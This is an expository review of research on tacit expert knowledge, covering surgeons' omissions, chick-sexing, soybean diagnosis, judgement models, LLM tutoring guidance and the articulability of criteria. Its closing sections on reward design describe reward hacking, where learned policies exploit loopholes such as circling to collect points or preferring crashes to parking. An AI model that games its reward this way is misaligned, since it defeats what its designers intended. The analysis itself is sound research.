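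Some omissions may not be signs of automatic knowledge, though. The checklist includes getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might think too obvious to mention. One of the decisions is whether to remove tissue with a hot or a cold wire loop, which a surgeon might not discuss if her patient had no tissue to remove. Sullivan and colleagues filmed each surgeon only once and do not report which items each surgeon missed.

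In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), Sullivan and four co-authors studied a different procedure, the cricothyrotomy, which makes an emergency opening in the front of the neck so that a patient can breathe. They again filmed three experts teaching, but also interviewed three other surgeons to help produce a reference list of 46 items. On average, the teachers omitted 71 per cent of the items of clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained *how* to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time.

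### The 70 per cent figure

Zehnder and colleagues write that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70 per cent of the decisions a task requires. They attribute the figure to a 2006 book on complex learning, edited by Jan Elen and Richard Clark. The book is older than the colonoscopy and cricothyrotomy studies, so the figure cannot have come from them, although those studies now seem to support it.

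In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), ten trauma surgeons described how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, in the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, five used instruments and visual aids, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The four who relied on memory omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. On a separate measure, the study reports that the interview was about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the other descriptions.

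Clark co-authored all three surgical studies, so much of the support for the 70 per cent figure comes from one group of connected researchers. Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017), a Toronto group, found fewer omissions. In *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*, they recorded three surgeons for each of five skills, such as stitching a wound and splinting a hand. On average, the surgeons left out between 27 and 40 per cent of the steps. These skills were simpler and the researchers counted every kind of step, so the result does not contradict a higher figure for difficult decisions, but it suggests that 70 per cent is a poor general rule.

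The samples are also too small to support a precise figure. The cricothyrotomy list contained only five decisions, so if each teacher had mentioned one more, the omission rate would have fallen from 73 to 53 per cent. Omission rates in these studies range from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths, depending on the procedure and on what counts as describing a step. The studies are good evidence that skilled surgeons leave out a lot, but not that pilots or tax lawyers would leave out the same percentage.

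### Who wrote the list?

A deeper problem with all these percentages is that researchers counted omissions using lists that came from interviews with experts. In the shunt study, the list was apparently the interview with one surgeon, which an eleventh surgeon then approved. If everyone who performs a colonoscopy relies on a certain feeling of resistance in the instrument, but no one mentions it in an interview, it will be missing from both the list and the lesson, and researchers won't count it as an omission.

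The lists can also make experts look more forgetful than they are. In the Toronto study, the three surgeons had only 30 to 48 per cent of the steps for each skill in common. A surgeon may be counted as omitting a step on the combined list because she works differently and never takes it.

The studies do show that much of what experts leave out can be put into words, because someone eventually did so for every item on the lists. Zehnder and colleagues give an example from intensive care for newborns. Interviews with expert nurses produced a set of cues for recognising early sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, and 36 per cent of the cues that led to correct diagnoses were missing from the medical literature and training materials. One was "sick eyes". Trainers could add this to a textbook, but a student would probably still need to see a few babies with sick eyes to know what it meant.

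Interviews may also produce plausible theories of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described. One check is whether the extra material helps learners. Zehnder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a large benefit from teaching based on cognitive task analysis, with an effect size of 0.87. If scores follow a bell curve, this would put the average student above roughly 80 per cent of the comparison group. But Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier comparisons did not separate the source of the material from the design of the lessons, so students may have learned more because the lessons were better organised.

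### A written rule for sexing chicks

Chick-sexing, which Thornton also discusses, is a better check because a chick's sex doesn't depend on what any expert says. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) reports that expert sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide and simply "see" the answer.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, investigated what experts see when they sex chicks. Biederman had studied published photographs of the chicks' genitals occasionally for almost two decades without finding the difference. The researchers watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, the difference was simple. A tiny bump called the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed with this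 description when they showed him a sketch. Some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

The researchers put this rule on a single sheet with a few small drawings and tested it on 36 students and academics who had never sexed a chick. Each participant judged 18 photographs twice. Half the participants spent about a minute reading the sheet between the two tests.

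Beginners scored about 60 per cent on the first test. Those who then read the sheet improved to 84 per cent, while the rest got slightly worse. Five professional sexers, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72 per cent on the same photographs.

This does not mean that a minute's reading can replace 24 years of work. The photographs came from a collection meant to show rare and difficult types, and the professionals had never worked from photographs. With real chicks, they can squeeze an ambiguous bead to see how its shape changes, and they report accuracy above 99 per cent. When the researchers weighted the photographs by how common each type was, the professionals' expected score rose to 84 per cent and the instructed beginners' to 90.

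The pattern of mistakes is more revealing than the scores. The correlation between the beginners' and the professionals' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards, so the two groups now tended to find the same pictures difficult. This suggests the rule captured much of what the professionals were responding to, though they may have reached the same answers in another way. Several professionals said they matched each chick to a remembered "type", and one had heard there were more than a thousand types for each sex.

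The result undermines the claim that nobody can put chick-sexing into words, because a short rule covers much of the visual part of the job for the common types. Unlike the trainees in Thornton's account, none of the professionals remembered seeing simple diagrams like these in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their answers. Biederman and Shiffrar think better pictures and instructions might have saved them much time, especially with the rare types that took some of them years to learn.

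But Carlson supplied the rule with the help of two psychologists who knew about shape perception. He pointed, and they described what he was pointing at.

### Three meanings of "cannot say"

An expert may leave out something she could have explained unaided, which Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. A plain request should be enough to get it. If she needs help putting it into words, specific questions, a film of her own work or another person's description may help. If she cannot put it into words even with help, an interview will not bring it out.

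The cricothyrotomy study gives a rough idea of how much falls into the first two groups. Adding up its averages shows that each surgeon mentioned about 18 of the 46 items while teaching. In the interview, they mentioned 20 (44 per cent) when asked to describe the procedure freely and 31 (66 per cent) with probing questions. A second plain request therefore added very little, whereas specific questions added eleven items. Three surgeons are too few for the exact numbers to carry much weight, but the pattern is what we would expect if most of the missing knowledge was hard to recall without a cue. In the shunt study, surgeons who made heavy use of the instruments and visual aids also gave more complete descriptions.

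Even after probing, each surgeon missed about 15 items on average. These items can be put into words, since they were on the list, and interviewing several experts can recover things that any one of them would miss. The evidence for medical procedures therefore mostly supports the "cannot say unaided" explanation.

How much experts cannot say at all remains an open question. Ericsson and Simon's account of memory suggests looking for this unspoken knowledge in rapid recognition and the fine details of movement, which may never have passed through attention. Interviews cannot measure it. A better test is to give a beginner a complete written account and see what she still cannot do. Biederman and Shiffrar did not expect the beginners they instructed to match professional chick sexers in a hatchery, where the work also depends on holding the chick and opening its vent with the right pressure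 from two thumbs and a finger.

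## Stated rules compared with models learned from decisions

Researchers can also look for what experts leave unsaid by comparing an expert's stated rules with her decisions. They write down her rules, train a program on her past decisions, and see which better predicts decisions not used in training. If the rules do worse, her decisions probably relied on something she did not state. Unlike the omission studies, this test does not require a complete list of steps.

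### Diagnosing soybean diseases

The best-known early comparison is *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1999; first published in 1980), from the University of Illinois. It tested two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. Plant pathologists supplied one set by describing how they make a diagnosis, and a learning program produced the other from examples. The learned rules did better on a few hundred test cases.

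*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) explains how the two sets worked in a later version of the system, which covered 17 diseases and described each plant by 41 properties, such as the month, the rainfall and the type of leaf spots. Mooney (1990) compared versions of the data and counted 15 diseases and 35 properties in the original paper.

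The pathologists' rules separated significant signs of a disease from signs that merely confirm it. For powdery mildew, the significant signs were abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper surface of the leaf, and an outbreak in August or September. Low rainfall and a normal or high temperature were confirmatory. The computer gave each disease a score:

score = 0.8 × (share of significant signs present) + 0.2 × (share of confirmatory signs present)

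A plant with all three significant signs of powdery mildew and one of the two confirmatory signs scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 for that disease. The same plant scored 0.79 for downy mildew. Because the system listed every disease within 0.2 of the top score, it would list both, with powdery mildew first.

The learning program started from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Programs of its type search for combinations of properties that fit all the examples of one disease and none of the others. Michalski and colleagues then ran both sets of rules on 340 cases:

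| | Pathologists' stated rules | Rules learned from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The learned rules have a large advantage when only the first diagnosis counts, but a small one when the whole list counts. So the pathologists had mostly named the right symptoms, but their rules misranked diseases that look alike. This may not have been entirely the pathologists' fault, because the researchers had assumed the 80/20 split between significant and confirmatory signs and applied it to every disease.

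The program's score of 100 per cent probably did not come from testing it on cases it had already seen. A copy of the data that later circulated among researchers has 290 cases for learning and a separate 340 for testing, which matches the number in the table. But the researchers chose the minimum score for a diagnosis and the method of combining signs by experimenting with each set of rules. If they used the same 340 cases for this, both sets of rules will look somewhat better than they were.

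The circulating data also had problems. In *Soybean data explanation*, Bloedorn (1992) passed on a note by Marion Edwards, who had tried and failed to reproduce the published results for the pathologists' rules. She found 144 plants recorded as having fallen over despite having normal stems, and suspected that someone had swapped "yes" and "no". After she corrected some contradictions, a version of the rules identified the right disease about 83 per cent of the time, averaged across diseases.

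One of Edwards's examples shows how such errors could favour a learning program. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. The circulating data agreed with the learned rule, but a different set of cases from Michalski agreed with the pathologists. If the same recording error runs through the learning and test cases, a program can learn the error and score higher for it, while a pathologist who describes the disease correctly scores lower. Edwards thought her data differed from the original, so this does not overturn the published result, but the 26-point difference in first diagnoses is not a reliable measure of what the pathologists failed to say.

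Another objection is that the experiment compared expert statements alone with expert statements plus examples. *Classification Accuracy* (Ben-David and Mandel, 1995) reports that the program started with some background knowledge from experts.

Later medical experiments separated learning from testing more clearly. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (1986), repeatedly drew a random 70 per cent of patients for learning and tested the resulting rules on the rest. For the recurrence of breast cancer, two short rules with seven conditions between them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for five specialists. For locating a primary tumour, the best learned rules were right 41 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for cancer specialists. But nobody asked these doctors to state their rules. The breast cancer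 program also learned from patients' outcomes five years after surgery rather than from doctors' decisions, so its success is not evidence that it learned the doctors' unspoken knowledge.

### Grading imaginary lecturers

Ben-David and Mandel wanted a comparison in which the program started with no expert knowledge. They asked business students in Jerusalem to grade a hundred imaginary lecturers. Each lecturer had marks from 0 to 4 for teaching important concepts, teaching method, raising interest and attitude to students, and each student gave an overall grade on the same scale. The students then wrote if-then rules to explain their grades. The researchers told them that the rules should match their grades, and that achieving this match was usually difficult.

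Of the 60 students who heard the instructions, 39 graded the lecturers and only 14 finished writing rules to their own satisfaction. Most of the 14 took less than twenty minutes to give the grades but more than an hour to write the rules. They wrote about 13 rules each.

For each student, the researchers trained a neural network on 70 per cent of the grades, then tested both the network and the student's rules on the remaining 30 per cent. The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades, was 0.319 for the networks and 1.269 for the rules. The networks were typically off by a bit more than half a grade and the rules by more than a whole grade. The network did better for all 14 students.

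These printed averages are slightly too low, apparently because Ben-David and Mandel divided each total by 15 instead of 14, but that affects every method equally. The rules seem to have predicted the students' grades less accurately than giving every lecturer the average grade would have. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so using the average would have produced an error of about 0.98.

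Some of this must be due to the format. Four marks with five possible values each make 625 kinds of lecturer, and 13 rules can easily miss some of them. Ben-David and Mandel do not explain how they scored a lecturer whom no rule covered. They acknowledge that the students were not experienced decision-makers, that imaginary lecturers gave them little reason to make an effort, and that the first draft of the rules was final, whereas a knowledge engineer would have gone back to an expert many times. But the results exclude the 25 students who graded lecturers and never finished their rules, and those students might have done even worse.

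The most useful result came from a method that Ben-David and Mandel included only as a benchmark. Linear regression predicts the overall grade from a weighted sum of the four marks:

predicted grade = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

Here x₁ to x₄ are the lecturer's marks, and b₀ to b₄ are five numbers fitted by regression to one student's grades. This formula had an average error of 0.533, and most of the difference from the networks was due to one student for whom it failed badly. For the other 13, it was more accurate than the written rules. So a simple, one-line description of how they graded existed for most of these students, but they could not find it in an hour of trying.

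### Formulas that imitate a judge

Psychologists had been fitting formulas of this kind to experts since about 1960. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had read the personality test profiles of 861 patients and estimated whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, then compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, the formula was slightly more accurate than the psychologist it was fitted to, with a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses against 0.28.

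A formula can be more accurate than a psychologist even though it is derived entirely from her judgments. The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired, or who has just seen a very disturbed patient, may judge the same profile differently. The formula keeps her general tendencies and leaves out the day-to-day variation.

The formula may not have captured the judge's hidden expertise. In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found that formulas with random weights did about as well as formulas fitted to judges' decisions, provided that each weight had the right sign. Weighting all the cues equally often did better still. The judge mainly contributed knowledge of which cues matter and whether each one raises or lowers the judgment, which experts can usually state. Michie had also found that specialists could say which measurements a program would need.

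A model that does an expert's job better than she does is weak evidence that she has tacit knowledge. A model that predicts her decisions better than her stated rules do, as in the lecturer experiment, is stronger evidence, because it is tested against what she actually does, including her mistakes and preferences.

Psychologists have also compared the weights in such formulas with the weights people say they use. A researcher might ask a judge to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, then estimate the weights from the judge's decisions. Spangher and colleagues cite Goldberg's study and earlier work by Paul Hoffman as part of a literature that found experts had poor insight into how they used cues. But in the recent studies of how people choose homes and films, stated and estimated weights mostly agreed quite well, which suggests that this is not true of every judgement.

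A mismatch can also be misleading. If candidates with good grades usually have good references too, it's hard to determine by regression which of them an admissions officer relies on, and the formula may be wrong where it contradicts her own account. Ben-David and Mandel avoided this problem by giving their imaginary lecturers random marks. Quite different weights can lead to similar predictions, so someone may state the wrong weights and still give a usable account of her decisions. The students might have done much better if the researchers had asked them for four weights instead of a set of if-then rules.

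### Advice for maths tutors

Having students write rules alone for an hour is a poor test of what a skilled interviewer could learn from an expert. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested the results of real interviews. It used excerpts from 700 online maths lessons with children in the first five years of school. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake and came with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert.

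In an earlier project, another team did a cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors and turned it into three steps: identify the child's type of error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is meant to achieve. For the new study, a language model, GPT-4o, read 320 of the excerpts with both replies and wrote its own account of how the experts decide what to say. Its accounts usually had more than three steps, and one had eight, including "Acknowledge the Student's Effort" and "Encourage Re-attempt".

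The researchers then gave each set of guidance to GPT-4o and had it reply to 122 new mistakes. They scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and averaged the three. Replies based on the experts' behaviour scored 0.246 points higher than those based on their interviews.

Next, they gave the guidance to people with no experience of tutoring maths, in groups of 85 to 99. They compared each novice's replies with an expert's reply to the same mistake, this time only on usefulness and caring. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the interview guidance scored 0.43 points below, and those with the guidance from behaviour scored 0.09 points above. The difference between the two kinds of guidance was 0.517 points.

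The first reason for caution is that GPT-4o also did the scoring. It rated the replies it wrote with the guidance from behaviour 0.675 points above the experts' own, which could mean that its replies were excellent or that the scale gives high scores for things language models do well. Another company's model gave broadly similar results. Eight experienced tutors also scored a sample of 40 replies, and their scores had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.71 overall, but only 0.54 for usefulness.

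The gain was also mostly in caring. Among the novices, the guidance from behaviour scored 0.82 points higher than the interview guidance on this measure, while the two did not differ significantly in usefulness. This is likely because advice to begin by acknowledging the child's effort is easy to follow. The experts had mentioned encouragement in their interviews, but only as one of many strategies. They could probably have put this knowledge into words if an interviewer had asked what they say first.

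The layout of the guidance also seems to have mattered. When GPT-4o had to condense what it had learned from the excerpts into three steps, like the experts' framework, its guidance no longer had a statistically significant advantage over the interview guidance. For novices, the advantage disappeared, with a remaining gap of 0.46 points for the condensed guidance and 0.43 for the interview guidance. A fair comparison of the content of the two kinds of guidance would therefore probably show a smaller difference than the headline figures.

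Two other results weaken the case for interviews without much strengthening the case for recordings. One set of guidance, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing any lessons, did as well as the experts' own. General tips for tutors from a college's website, which did not mention maths, matched the guidance from behaviour on overall score but scored 0.40 points lower for usefulness, so GPT-4o apparently did learn something specific from the excerpts about helping a child correct a mistake in maths.

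The size of the effect also depended on the model. When Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, wrote guidance from the same kind of excerpts, its guidance did worse than the experts' framework. Examples of expert behaviour help only a reader who can see what they have in common, and Polanyi thought much the same about pupils.

### What written criteria miss

Spangher and colleagues asked how much of a judgement anyone could put into written criteria, whereas the experiments so far tested what particular people managed to say. Their programs searched for the best criteria they could find, using examples of texts that people had and had not rewarded, along with a bank of criteria from existing rubrics and guidelines. If the resulting list still predicts people's choices less well than a model that learns directly from those choices, the experts' poor memory cannot be the reason.

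The study uses three models. The *verifiable* model has only program checks, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass. The *articulated* model adds the written criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning" for fiction. The *full* model also learns directly from the texts and choices.

To compare them, Spangher and colleagues used a measure called AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose a model scores one joke that readers voted up and one that they did not, both chosen at random. The AUC is the probability that it gives the higher score to the popular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The *articulability gap* is the AUC of the full model minus that of the articulated model. Because some choices are much easier to predict than others, it is more informative to ask what share of the full model's advantage over guessing the written criteria can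 match:

articulable share = (AUC of articulated model − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For votes on jokes posted to Reddit, the articulated model had an AUC of 0.721 and the full model 0.760. The articulability gap is therefore 0.039, and the articulable share is 0.221 / 0.260, or 85 per cent. The same calculation for one task in each field gives very different results:

| Field | Judgement | Verifiable | Articulated | Full | Articulable share |
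|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Stories on a news site's homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Coding | Votes for answers on Stack Overflow | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Law and policy | Public comments that got an official response | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Humour | Votes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Mathematics | Votes for answers on a maths forum | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
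| Academia | Citations of papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Fiction | Votes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

The articulable share also varies between tasks within a field. It is high for coding overall, but people want more than correct code, and stated criteria missed 28 per cent of what the full model could predict about which code changes maintainers accepted.

The differences between the models can look small but still affect choices. Spangher and colleagues looked at groups of papers for which the articulated model and the full model made different predictions about which paper researchers would cite most. The full model was correct 4.4 times as often as the articulated model.

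The search may have missed some good criteria. For stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, but the curve was levelling off at about 0.668, far below the full model's 0.792. The researchers also estimated the value of criteria they had not found, using a method that ecologists apply to undiscovered species. If each new search keeps finding things nobody has seen before, many probably remain. The searches did keep finding new criteria, but these improved the predictions less and less.

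The full model may instead have learned something irrelevant to quality. For example, stories posted at a busy time of day might get more votes, and a model could learn to recognise them by their topic. Spangher and colleagues looked for such features and removed their influence in several ways. In the strictest test, the full model still outperformed the written criteria on only three of 13 tasks: votes for stories, citations of papers, and agreement with public comments on proposed regulations. The margin on the regulation task was within the noise.

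This test probably removes too much, because it discards everything that correlates with a suspect feature. If longer stories are better partly because they have room to develop, the test discards that advantage too. The researchers therefore call the other ten tasks uninformative instead of counting them as failures. Still, the evidence is much stronger for fiction and citations than for the collection as a whole. Only 28 of the collection's 42 tasks had the results needed to calculate a gap.

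### Expert picks and popular jokes

Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria could account for the largest share of what was predictable about selections by editors and prize juries, a smaller share for decisions by gatekeepers such as peer reviewers, and the smallest for votes by large crowds. This is the reverse of what one would expect if expertise is hard to put into words. In academia, the share was 64 per cent for which papers a conference singled out, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations.

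Spangher and colleagues connect this to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. Across the 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46). They also suggest that a jury may have to defend its choice, which would encourage it to rely on reasons it can state, whereas Reddit users don't have to justify their votes.

A small gap between the articulated model and the full model may also mean that the full model failed to learn what the experts knew. For an annual list of the fifty best very short stories, the articulated model had an AUC of 0.605, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the full model did no better. The editor's taste may be largely tacit and too hard for either model to learn, in which case the calculation treats it as noise. In general, Spangher and colleagues found no relationship between how predictable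 a judgement was and its articulable share. This is evidence against this explanation for the overall pattern, but not for individual tasks such as this one.

The gap therefore measures only preferences that many people share and that a model can learn from text. It may miss most of what makes one editor better than another, which is usually the knowledge that someone recording an expert wants.

Humour had an articulable share of 85 per cent, which suggests that people can explain jokes. This also surprised Spangher and colleagues, who had expected jokes to be among the hardest texts to judge by written criteria. The strongest criteria included whether a joke misdirects the listener before a reveal and whether people would share it.

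"Would people share it?" is a strange explanation, though, because it names the result the writer wants without saying how to get it. A language model can apply this criterion because it has read many jokes and has some sense of which ones spread. Much the same is true of "micro-tension". The words on the list are short, but readers need a lot of knowledge to use them, like the apprentice who has to see what a cook means by "like this".

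Spangher and colleagues accept that what counts as articulable depends on who applies the criteria. When they gave three other language models the same criteria for jokes, word for word, the AUC fell from 0.752 to between 0.679 and 0.699. Some of the drop may have occurred because the search had tailored the criteria to the original model. An articulable share of 85 per cent therefore means that a language model which already knows a good deal about jokes needs little more than the list, not that a beginner with the list could judge jokes 85 per cent as well.

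### From judgements to actions

The experiments give fairly good evidence that examples of someone's judgement can contain more information than that person's stated rules. The lecturer experiment is the most direct, despite its amateur judges, and the results for fiction and citations suggest that some judgements contain more than anyone's written criteria. But in nearly every case the learner only had to classify or score something it was given, and its output did not affect what it was judging or what came next. For example, a wrong diagnosis did not change the soybean plant, nor did the grade given to one imaginary lecturer affect the next.

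A cyclist who leans too far puts herself in a new situation. A program learning from her would also need to learn what to do there, and a good rider may never have recorded it. The tutoring study comes closest to a demonstration, since the experts' replies are actions in response to a situation. But each excerpt stopped after one reply, the experts were not actually teaching the children they wrote to, and nobody found out whether a child then got the answer right.

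The learners also had unusual help in choosing inputs. Ben-David and Mandel's students could base their grades only on the four marks, and the networks received the same four. Someone recording a cyclist has to decide whether to measure her hand pressure, the direction of her gaze and the wind, and may leave out the one that matters.

In at least one driving comparison where actions do have consequences, the nuPlan benchmark, the hand-written rules of PDM-Closed outperformed FlowDrive, which learned from recorded drives. But those rules came from engineers who could test them in a simulator and revise them, not from drivers explaining how they drive.

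## Writing the goal as a reward function

People who design reward functions also test and revise what they write, but they have to express a goal as numbers rather than a method as rules. They often do this badly even when they know exactly what they want.

### Features, weights and a car that crashes

A designer usually starts by choosing features, which are measurable things that matter to the task, such as distance covered or collisions. She gives each feature f a weight w and adds them up:

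R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

She then trains a policy on this reward, watches what it does, and adjusts the features or the weights until she is satisfied.

Suppose a reward function gives a car 1 point for every kilometre driven and subtracts 100 points for every crash. A car that crashes every 101 kilometres gains one point overall per crash, while a parked car earns nothing. This reward therefore favours driving over parking for any car that averages more than 100 kilometres between crashes. By comparison, American drivers average several hundred thousand kilometres between crashes recorded by police.

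The designer chose sensible features here but gave one of them the wrong weight. Weights need more care in a reward function than in the weighted formulas psychologists used to predict experts' judgements, where roughly right weights were often good enough. The learning program searches for whatever behaviour earns the most points, so a badly chosen weight can make dangerous behaviour score highest.

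### What published driving rewards pay for

Real designers have made this mistake. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. Knox and colleagues studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and the other details that define the learning problem, so they usually needed help from the researchers who had written the paper.

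They developed eight checks that a designer can make without training anything new. Four of them reveal definite faults:

- The reward pays for a style of driving instead of for results.
- It ranks two drives in an order that people would reject.
- It accepts more risk than people would.
- Trained policies have found a loophole in it.

The other four are warning signs: a missing feature, two features that count the same outcome, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description.

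Knox and colleagues checked how reward functions rank a car that crashes halfway to its destination against a car that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

The risk check is stricter. On a 10-kilometre trip, the reward in the example above gives 10 points for arriving, 5 − 100 = −95 for crashing halfway, and 0 for staying parked. Driving and parking are equally good when the probability p of arriving satisfies

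10p − 95(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p ≈ 0.905. So this reward ranks the crash below parking, as it should, but still favours setting out when nine trips in a hundred end in a crash.

All nine published rewards failed the risk check. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States and still be acceptable. The estimate is rough and counts only crashes reported to the police, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but none of this comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

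A designer might defend a small penalty as an aid to learning. If a crash loses the car a million points, a car that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. But the designer then has to specify the final penalty and treat the smaller ones as temporary.

*Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide learning. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 publications, with rewards for such things as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Like the rules of thumb that an instructor gives a learner driver, these rewards leave out when to ignore them. A car that loses points for changing lanes has a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One research team reported that its racing cars did not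 take the best line because they were rewarded for staying in the middle of the track.

There is a safe way to give hints. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can assign a value Φ to every state and add the following to the reward without changing which policies are best:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it. If γ = 1, a car that drives in a circle back to its starting state gains no net reward from the hint. This closes a common loophole, in which a car circles repeatedly to collect points for progress. None of the eight closely studied papers that clearly used shaping mentioned such a guarantee.

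*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, based on comparing the person's ranking of different patterns of behaviour with the reward function's. According to the paper, the result may be unreliable if the preferences people give do not reflect what they really believe.

### Thirty experts and a hungry robot

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had tuned them by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) then watched people do this. They gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour each to train a simulated robot.

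The robot moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps and scores a point for each one on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

The goal could hardly have been clearer. Participants could have used the score itself as the reward, and every algorithm on offer was able to learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of them added hints of their own, and 16 of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant's numbers show how this happened:

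| The robot is | Task score per step | Participant's reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant had reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and thirst is worse than hunger. Under this reward, however, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. The robot collects 0.3 points per step there, but on the way to the food it may become thirsty and lose one point per step until it gets back. Like this participant, 83 per cent of participants chose numbers by asking how good each situation was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that the robot would add up its rewards over time.

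These designers failed for a different reason from the surgeons who left steps out of their lessons. The designers knew the goal, which the researchers had given them as a formula, but they mistranslated it into rewards.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward that suits one learning program suits another. They trained robots on 5,196 different rewards and ranked them by how well the robots did on the real score. Changing one setting, the learning rate, almost completely reshuffled the ranking. The correlation between the two orders was 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. They then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The same reward led to an average total of 232,055 points over 5,000 rounds of training with one algorithm and 107 with another. The gap narrowed when the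 researchers repeated the test with more runs, but remained large.

A reward that someone tunes by trial and error may therefore suit only the algorithm they used, and stop working when they switch to a better one. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, and report it for 15 of the 22 participants their test applied to. That figure is weaker evidence than the large experiments, because it counts anyone who discarded a reward that beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms, by as little as 20,000 points out of a theoretical maximum of a million. All the results also come from a single simple task.

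Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners of the grid, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. This fits *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. On this view, a robot that meets an unfamiliar kind of terrain should act cautiously, because the designer probably never considered what reward to give it there.

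### When a higher score cannot make things worse

*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the written reward without doing what its author wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when it is impossible. They call the written reward the proxy, and distinguish it from the true reward, which captures everything the designer wants. J(π) is the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies for which

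J_proxy(π₁) < J_proxy(π₂) but J_true(π₁) > J_true(π₂).

A program that moved from policy π₁ to policy π₂ would raise its score but do a worse job. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the score never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards the robot only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to her.

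The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability one half, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy scores them 0.5 and 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

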